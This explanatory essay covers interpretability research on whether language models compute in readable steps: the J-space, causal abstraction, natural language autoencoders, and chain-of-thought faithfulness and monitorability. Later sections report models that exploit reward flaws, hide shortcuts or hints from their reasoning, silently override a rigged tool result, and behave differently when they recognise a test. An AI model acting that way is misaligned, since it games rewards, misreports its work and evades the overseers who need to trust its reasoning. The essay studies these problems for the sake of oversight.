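A word on the list might only reflect a calculation that takes place elsewhere. To test this, the researchers measured how much of the model's activation pattern lay along each of two words' directions, then swapped the amounts. For instance, a pattern with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 units of "ant" would end up with 0.2 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The rest of the pattern would stay the same.

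The first example was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8, but after the swap it answered 6. In another test, the model was about to rhyme "night" with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" at every token produced "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it.

Researchers tested Claude models on 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step. When they swapped the intermediate concept for a random alternative of the same kind, Haiku 4.5 gave the matching answer in 54% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of its depth. The model therefore seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number of legs. This timing is evidence against the possibility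 that the direction for "ant" already contains a little of "6", in which case the swap would merely insert the answer.

Another worry is that the lens may find only the concepts it was built to find. The researchers therefore constructed a pattern for each intermediate concept without it, by averaging the activations from different prompts that implied the same concept and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They divided each pattern into a part inside the J-space, which usually explained 10% to 15% of its variation, and a remainder. On 90 questions, they swapped each part separately:

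| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part of the pattern inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The small part of a concept's pattern that lies inside the J-space had most of the effect on the answer. The last row suggests that the rest affects the answer mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

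The experiment most relevant to systematicity tested whether one representation can serve many purposes. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to the correct ones for China. If the model had stored a separate representation of France for each type of question, the same replacement should not have changed all three answers. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when their strength was doubled.

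It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. It failed mostly where the original word had been only weakly present. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of a number may differ from the direction for the number's name, but Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell which.

### What survives without the J-space

For some tasks, the model uses the same information without passing it through the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages, although the name of the language appeared on the lens's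 lists about as often in every task.

The separation was clearer in a task involving line lengths. A model continuing text with fixed line lengths has to track how many characters it has written, but no numbers appeared in the J-space as it wrote. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not affect where the model broke its lines. The network can evidently use a character count to break lines without putting it in the J-space, and bring the count there when a question requires it.

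The researchers then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten strongest word directions from the activations at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the direction for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing it could simply have stopped the model from saying its answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

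They repeated this with a set of 14 tasks:

| Little or no loss, even under heavy suppression | Fell well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model left intact |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Two-step questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Answering quiz questions freely |
| Judging whether a review is positive | Summarizing and translating |
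| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

The second column contains more than multi-step reasoning. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't need the J-space, which matches the multiple-choice results but not the quiz results, where the model had to produce the answer itself. The division may depend as much on whether the model chooses or composes an answer as on the number of steps.

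The model's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written text held the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have held.

The researchers call tasks that a model can still do when the J-space is suppressed "automatic", by analogy with things people do without concentrating. They also suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" for language models. Under that definition, automatic tasks would not need the J-space by definition, so the substantive claim is that this one intervention separates tasks in roughly the way people would expect. The researchers admit that they cannot predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

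### What the lens misses

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two separate words, and some concepts may be spread over so many words that a reader wouldn't recognize them. Some lists make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise or something they failed to understand. They also can't rule out that the early layers hold similar content in a form the lens can't detect, and they don't know what brings a concept into the J-space. Most of their evidence comes from a few Anthropic models, and they leave open whether smaller models have an equally rich J-space.

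The lens gives an unordered collection of words, which is its most important limit for the old debate. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same complaint about representing a sentence as a set of features. If "loves", "John" and "Mary" were all on the list, a reader still wouldn't know who loves whom. The model may well represent the relations in some other way, because it answers questions about them correctly, but the lens doesn't show how.

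Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space through global workspace theory. In this neuroscience theory, many specialized processes in the brain work in parallel, and a shared workspace makes a small selection of information available to all of them. The researchers take no position on whether language models have experiences.

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), by two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, finds the parallel convincing in several respects, including the J-space's selectivity and its use of one representation for many purposes. But they note that a brain can sustain a thought by passing signals around in loops, while a transformer passes them through its layers only once for each token. In their theory, the brain's workspace also has dedicated neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its neurons with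 everything else. An early estimate that the J-space held 25 concepts seemed high to them compared with the three or four items in human working memory, though they think many of the 25 are facets of one idea.

In their first draft, they asked for evidence that content enters the J-space all at once instead of gradually, and the Anthropic team added an experiment on this. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", with a blend of two country names in place of the country. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly as the blend shifted from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the layers, where the J-space begins, the activations stayed close to those for the first country and then switched abruptly to those for the second.

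Symbols are all-or-none, in that a sentence can contain the word "France" but not 60% of it. Dehaene and Naccache note that J-space activity concentrates on a few words at a time, as they would expect from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, but they don't consider all-or-none entry fully demonstrated.

Another test they had proposed shows that one of these states affects the model's output. The model read a passage that implied a country without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. It then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the implied country from the early part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name it. But the removal made the model about five times as likely to name that country when it was supposed to name a different one, apparently because the model has to represent a country before it can avoid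 naming it.

### How symbol-like the steps are

These experiments indicate that on some problems, a language model passes through a few states that people can name, in an order they would recognize, and that changing one of these states changes the conclusion. The claim that networks have no readable intermediate steps is therefore false for those problems. The J-space accounts for a small share of the model's activity, but two-step questions became almost impossible for the model without it.

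The computation between those states looks less symbolic. The lens shows 21 and then 42, but not how the model added 4 to 17 or doubled the result. If Opus 4.5 adds roughly as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, each of these steps combines many partial results in parallel. The lens lists only the results, without the rules that MYCIN's trace included to show how each line led to the next.

The evidence partly supports both sides of the 1988 debate. A single representation of "France" used to answer questions about capitals, languages and continents is the kind of reusable part that Fodor and Pylyshyn said thought requires. The swaps fail often enough to suggest that these parts are approximate and vary with context, as Smolensky expected, although an imperfect lens would also produce failures. The evidence for rules that apply regardless of what the words mean is narrower and comes from simple patterns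 like ABA.

How much a user could learn from such steps depends on the task. A question that forces a model to work out one thing before another may leave a readable sequence of steps. Judging whether a review is positive hardly required the J-space, and flagging a scan or sorting loan applications may be closer to that task than to long arithmetic. If so, some of the decisions people most want explained would have the fewest steps to read.

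## When is a stepwise description of a network true?

In one sense, researchers already know everything that causes a network's output, because the weights and the input determine it completely. They want a much shorter account in terms people understand, such as "it finds the state, then the capital". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a way to test whether such an account describes what happens inside the network or only sounds plausible.

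We can treat a stepwise description of a network as an algorithm with variables, such as a state and its capital. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if each variable corresponds to some of the network's activations, and changing a variable affects the algorithm's answer in the same way as changing the corresponding activations affects the network's answer.

### Adding three numbers

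*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y first and then add z. If the network does the same, some of its activations should hold the sum x + y.

An interchange intervention tests this by copying activations from one run into another. Suppose the network answers 6 when given 1, 2 and 3, and 15 when given 4, 6 and 5. A researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replaces the activations at the suspected location with those from the other run. In the algorithm, the same swap changes the intermediate sum from 3 to 10, so the answer should be 10 + 3 = 13. Other answers would suggest that the location holds something else:

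| What the copied activations hold | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| x + y | 13 |
| only x | 9 |
| only y | 10 |
| y + z | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 |
| nothing that later layers use | 6 |

The last row shows why researchers intervene instead of just reading the activations. A location might contain a perfect record of x + y that the rest of the network doesn't use.

One match could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If each number is a whole number from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ways to pair them, so researchers usually test a sample.

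*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this method to GPT-2 small, a language model, as it adds three numbers. At each layer, the model might have added none of the numbers yet, any one of the three pairs, or all three numbers. An algorithm may match only some of the swaps, for example if the model adds x + y first for some inputs and y + z first for others. The paper therefore combines several algorithms into a more accurate description.

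### Right answers from the wrong steps

An algorithm can give the same answer as a network for every input and still describe its steps wrongly. Geiger and colleagues present a tiny network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, p and q. It has three hidden neurons:

- neuron 1 computes p − q, or 0 if that is negative;
- neuron 2 computes q − p, or 0 if that is negative;
- neuron 3 computes p + q.

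The output is half the total. For 7 and 4, the activations are 3, 0 and 11, so the output is 7.

Geiger and colleagues use this network to show how researchers can simplify a description by leaving out some neurons, merging others and grouping their values. This produces an algorithm that checks which number is larger and then outputs that number. It always gives the right answer, but an interchange intervention contradicts it. When the inputs are 1 and 9, the activations of neurons 1 and 2 are 0 and 8. Copying these activations into the run on 7 and 4 corresponds to changing the result of the check to "the second number is larger", so the algorithm outputs 4, but the network outputs half of 0 + 8 + 11, which is 9.5.

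A different algorithm does match. It adds the gap between the two numbers to their sum and halves the result. With the sum of 11 and the gap of 8 from the other run, it also gives 9.5.

### When any algorithm fits any network

In these examples, the researcher knows which neurons to swap. In a larger network, a variable may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore convert a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, swap some entries in that list, and convert it back. They usually find this conversion by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

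Most studies allow only linear mappings, in which each new entry is a weighted sum of the activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it, any algorithm for a task fits any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can form a list, even an infinite one, as texts can.
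- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

They consider these assumptions reasonable for most practical purposes, though they acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

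The theorem holds because an unrestricted mapping can act as a lookup table. The activations identify the input, so the mapping can match them to the sum of x and y even if the network never adds the two. After the swap, the reverse mapping can convert the algorithm's answer into activations that make the network output it. Because the mapping itself can carry out the algorithm, a perfect score provides almost no information about the network.

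Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They gave language models sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm uses the order of the names to choose between them. With a flexible mapping, it reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on untrained models with random weights. It also fitted, less closely, trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that could not do the task.

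The choice of mapping can also change what researchers conclude about a network that can do its task. In a small network that compares pairs of objects, linear mappings fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept the result of each comparison. With flexible mappings, this difference disappeared.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that researchers can find it. For one algorithm on the comparison task, accuracy stayed near 50%. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on only 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% on those examples, so it had probably memorized them.

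### Limiting the mapping and testing new names

Researchers can go back to linear mappings, which are too limited to act as arbitrary lookup tables. In a model with 410 million parameters, the linear mapping's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the names task. The most flexible mapping was nearly perfect before the model had learned anything.

But a linear mapping can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts this way, including numbers, which language models represent on a helix. They therefore argue that researchers may miss real steps if they limit mappings strictly and find false ones if they limit them loosely, with no principled way to choose between the two. They recommend using linear mappings when there is reason to think the relevant information is stored linearly, and otherwise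 weighing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

Testing on new inputs does not require an assumption about how the network stores information. Sutter and colleagues tested their mappings on names that had not been used in training them. Even the flexible mapping failed on the network with random weights. On the trained network, it still worked perfectly, and the linear mapping worked fairly well. A network that has learned the task treats new names like the old ones, but a lookup table has no entries for them. This is good evidence that the test can separate real structure from memorization, although it comes from one task and one size of model.

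### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without flexible mappings, several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also detect separately the two cases where one input is 1 and the other is 0, as the bank's three neurons did.

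The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits that compute the function on their own. The search found 85 perfect ones. On average, a circuit's neurons had about 536 consistent interpretations as logical operations such as "and" and "or", for a total of 45,543 across all the circuits.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, because they attribute different steps to the network or place the same step in different neurons.

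The number of explanations rose quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues enlarged each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. They found no network with exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

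"Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, which may be part of the reason so many explanations fit the network, since four cases can rule out only a few. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many more kinds of task from far more inputs, so fewer rival explanations may fit them. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to such models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

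They discuss several remedies. One is to choose the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this left more than one candidate, and a slightly longer explanation might still be the true one. A stricter test would require an explanation that accounts for all of the network's states, and evidence that any component it leaves out has no effect. Researchers could also test explanations against several criteria instead of relying on one score.

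Another option is to accept more than one explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, if an explanation only has to help people predict or control a network, several might work. An explanation of this kind would satisfy an engineer who wants to correct a fault, but it would not entitle a bank to tell an applicant that its network had checked their income before checking their missed payment.

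### Putting an activation into words

All these tests require someone to propose an algorithm or interpret a circuit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to describe activations in ordinary English.

The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts both copies to reduce

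average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus this error divided by the error from always guessing the average activations. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the score is 0.7. Their trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

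This objective does not directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the descriptions probably do not rely on a private code.

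The descriptions contain false statements. One description, produced for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. Such mistakes can persist through training because a wrong detail about the right subject may still help the reconstructor. Deleting false statements harmed the reconstruction less than deleting true ones, but false statements related to the passage were more useful than unrelated ones. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training.

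Statements were more often true when they described the general theme of a passage rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several tokens. The researchers rely on these patterns when they read descriptions of the model's thinking. However, they could only check statements about the passage, so the patterns may not hold for statements about the model's thinking.

### Testing the descriptions

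Interventions provide some evidence that the descriptions capture information the model uses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

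In another test, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, and changed the activations accordingly, odd answers became more common. The edit seems to have changed how the model represented the reward, because it did not name a number. But the behaviour depended on small details of the setup and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

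The descriptions have also helped researchers find the causes of odd behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker long before it replied. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

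Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more systematic test. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, which made it behave strangely, for example by putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI agent then had to work out why. Without access to the training data, the agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it used the descriptions, and in less than 3% when it used other tools.

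It is harder to check what the descriptions reveal about a model's unspoken beliefs, because nobody can observe those beliefs directly. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test questions to sound more realistic generally reduced the measured rate or left it unchanged, as one would expect if the descriptions reflected a real suspicion. However, on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the descriptions showed this suspicion less often than the model's written reasoning did, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

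Even an accurate description covers only what the activations contain at one point. It does not show how the model computed that content or what the next layers do with it, so it cannot replace a stepwise account. The verbalizer is also a large neural network, and it may infer things that the activations do not contain. It writes hundreds of tokens about each set of activations, which takes too much computation to repeat for every token of a long conversation.

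Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they test by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

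### What became of complete reverse-engineering

The most ambitious researchers hoped to turn a whole network into an algorithm people could understand. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing this goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that nearly complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, while partial understanding had already proved useful. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how well these rebuilt a network's activations, but could not tell how much an improvement on that measure added to their understanding of the network.

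The team now chooses tasks on which success would be clear evidence of progress towards safer AI. In one of its examples, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in a set of safety tests, but it had often identified the tests as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did not need a complete description of the network to find this.

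The post does not rule out the original goal succeeding with more time and investment. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team, summarizes Nanda's view more bleakly. In his summary, the most ambitious version is probably dead, and there is no clear path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

Some readers of the DeepMind post objected to the change. One argued that curiosity drives the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would be useful. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements.

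Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, which described a similar shift at Anthropic, mostly cited urgency. Urgency is a reason to work on other problems first, but it isn't evidence that networks have no accurate stepwise description.

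## Is a model's written reasoning what produced its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read these steps, whereas researchers find it hard to extract a stepwise account from a network's activations. But a model predicts this text like any other, so the steps it writes may or may not be the ones that led to its answer.

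### Writing as working memory

A transformer passes each token through its layers once, from first to last. At any layer, attention can bring in information about earlier tokens, but only what the layers below have computed. In a 50-layer model, a chain of calculations that each need the previous result can therefore run through at most 50 layers, however long the prompt is. The model then has to write a token, which enters the first layer on the next pass, and the chain can continue. In the standard design, writing a token is the only way to get a result from the last layer back to the first.

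Suppose a borrower owes 1,000 at 1% interest a month and pays back 110, 109 and 108 in the first three months. The balance is 900 after one month (1,000 + 10 − 110), 800 after two and 700 after three. A large model might be able to work out three months without writing anything down, but three years of irregular payments would be much harder. If it writes down each balance, it only has to work out one month at a time, because it can read the previous balance in its own text.

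The written text holds much less information than the activations behind it. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,084 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the residual stream of a large model contains thousands of numbers for every token. A long calculation has to pass through this narrow channel repeatedly, usually as words people can read.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that even if a model only imitates the way people set out their working, the imitation is itself a kind of reasoning, because it can produce new information. In the loan example, it produces a balance that isn't in the prompt. The paper also compares the process to people's fast, intuitive thinking, which relies more on experience than on checking each step.

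### An answer reached before the text

A model's written reasoning can produce its answer, but it doesn't always. A model that can answer a question in a single pass may still write several paragraphs first, because its training rewarded answers that came with working. Research using the Jacobian lens has shown that a model can hold intermediate results it never writes down.

A researcher can test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by changing the text. Suppose the researcher stops the model after the second month, replaces the balance of 800 with 600, and lets it continue. If the model uses the written balance, it will work out 600 + 6 − 108 = 498. If it already had the answer, it may still write 700. The test is imperfect because a model that spots and corrects the mistake will also write 700, though the correction usually appears in the text.

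Changing the written reasoning also cannot reveal a cause that acted before the reasoning began. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports such a case, in which language models relied more on sources that sounded methodical, regardless of whether the statistics in them were possible. The researchers ran four models with written reasoning on and off. In both modes, each model's reliance on a source differed by no more than 0.03 between valid and impossible statistics. Reasoning changed the scores in other ways, but it neither caused this weakness nor corrected it. A reader who checked the reasoning could find every sentence sensible and still miss why the model relied on the source.

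Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is a simpler case. The model wrote the account after giving the answer, so the account cannot have contributed to the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can contribute, which makes it better evidence of how the model got its answer than an explanation the user asks for later.

### Counting unmentioned hints

Researchers have mostly tested faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to answer "A" to a new question, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer. These models wrote out their reasoning only when the prompt asked for it, and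 they had not been specially trained to do so.

Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in writing, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put each multiple-choice question to a model twice, once as it stood and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that an expert favoured the answer, and another was a file that seemed to contain the key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers took the hint to have influenced it, and checked whether the reasoning admitted this:

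faithfulness rate = cases that admit the hint / cases the hint influenced

Averaged over six kinds of hint, the rate was 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

*Lie to Me* (2026) applies a similar test to 12 open-weight models and reports much higher rates of faithfulness. Of 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, a language model acting as judge counted 69.7% as faithful. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and could differ widely even between models from the same developer.

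DeepSeek-R1 got 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in *Lie to Me*, so the difference between the studies probably comes largely from the choice of questions and hints and from what counts as admitting a hint. It doesn't show that models became two or three times as honest in a year. *Lie to Me* also scored the same texts by a second method, which gave an average of 82.6% and reversed the order of two OLMo models, so a single percentage means little unless readers know how it was scored. The judge counted 81.0% of the 32-billion-parameter model's cases as faithful and 56.9% of the 7-billion-parameter model's, whereas the second method gave 71.9% for the larger model and 80.2% for the smaller.

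A related paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), separates the reasoning from the answer that follows it. It covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A reader would learn of the hint from the reasoning in nearly nine out of ten of these cases, but from the answer alone in about a third. The final answer is also text the model wrote to explain itself, and on this evidence it is a much worse guide than the reasoning.

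Hint tests can overstate or understate how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. Models choose their tokens partly at random, so some answers would have switched without the hint, and the test then wrongly counts the hint as an omitted influence. The tests also miss any influence that researchers didn't think to plant. They provide little evidence about hard problems, because a model can use a hint in a single pass without writing about it, while a calculation too long for one pass has to leave some trace in the text.

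### Where the text is informative

This is why many safety researchers value written reasoning despite the hint tests. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models which "think" in human language give developers a rare opportunity to notice an intention to misbehave. They say that monitoring this reasoning misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, and they ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

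*Monitoring Monitorability* supports the first half of that view. In practical settings, monitors that read a model's reasoning detected more than monitors that saw only its actions, and the leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning was typically more informative, but in Chen and colleagues' hint tests the unfaithful texts were on average longer than the faithful ones.

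The two sets of findings are compatible. Reasoning that leaves out a hint may still report the calculation correctly, and a monitor does not need a complete account of the causes to notice that a model is planning something it should not do. Incomplete written reasoning is most misleading when a reader concludes that a factor played no part because the model did not mention it.

### What models can do without writing, in late 2026

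The argument that hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning depends on how much the model can do in a single pass, and that amount has grown quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests models before their release. Its technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

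One of its tests uses mathematics problems that the model has to answer without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the test had solved only problems that would take such a student about six minutes or less. Both times are estimates of difficulty, not of how long the model took. A good student would normally write a page or more to solve a 40-minute problem, so Astra can now do a good deal of mathematics without writing out the steps.

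OpenAI looked for the causes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The study found that ability without written reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls, and also with some changes to the architecture. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −average of ln p )

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and if it is always one in five, the perplexity is 5. One plausible reason for the link is that texts often print results without their working, so a model that predicts such texts well has to work some things out internally.

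draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together, and calls on all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The post also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing a token. If the reports are correct, Astra has another route for sending results back to earlier layers, and the limit that made writing necessary applies to it less strictly.

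A model that could reason silently might still write out most of its reasoning, so developers also measure how much a model can control what its written reasoning shows. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at this, and took the result as good news. In two families of open-weight models, control improved somewhat with size but quickly got worse with more training after the initial stage and with longer reasoning. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, can increase control, as can training on text written by other models. The later study does not make the earlier one wrong, since different kinds of further training may well have different effects, but it makes the earlier result much less reassuring.

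The AI Security Institute likewise found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to. They still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words, and the institute has no figures on how often models do something similar without being instructed to. The trend is also uneven. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

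*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the public argument that followed Astra's release. Safety researchers said the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of Korbak's co-authors and has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. That group asked for reports on the subject, and the European Union's code of practice now provides for such reports to be filed with its AI Office. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

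### What happens when training touches the reasoning

Written reasoning can also become less informative if developers train on it directly, so that the reasoning itself affects the model's score. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect for reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to score well without doing the task properly. The estimate comes from a small existing training run, separate from any production model.

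According to the passage Cheng quotes, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decrease in mentions.

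If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, the model would have taken 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46.

Training can also push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

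I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H is uncertainty in bits. If a model approves half of all loans, a reader who has not seen its reasoning has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next decision. If the reasoning lets the reader predict every decision with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has provided 0.53 bits of information.

The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons, and the reasoning improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the text became more relevant to the final answer and a better basis for predicting unsafe responses. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to satisfy one.

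But written reasoning can predict an answer without having produced it. Suppose a model's decision to refuse a loan is fixed before it writes three paragraphs in favour of refusal. The text would predict the decision perfectly, so the mutual information between them would be high, and the text could still omit the real cause.

### Can a model report its own states?

Another approach is to ask a model directly what is going on inside it. But a plausible reply proves little, because the training data are full of people's descriptions of their own thoughts. In 2025, Lindsey found a way to check such replies by first placing a known "thought" in the network. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the procedure to targeted digital neurosurgery.

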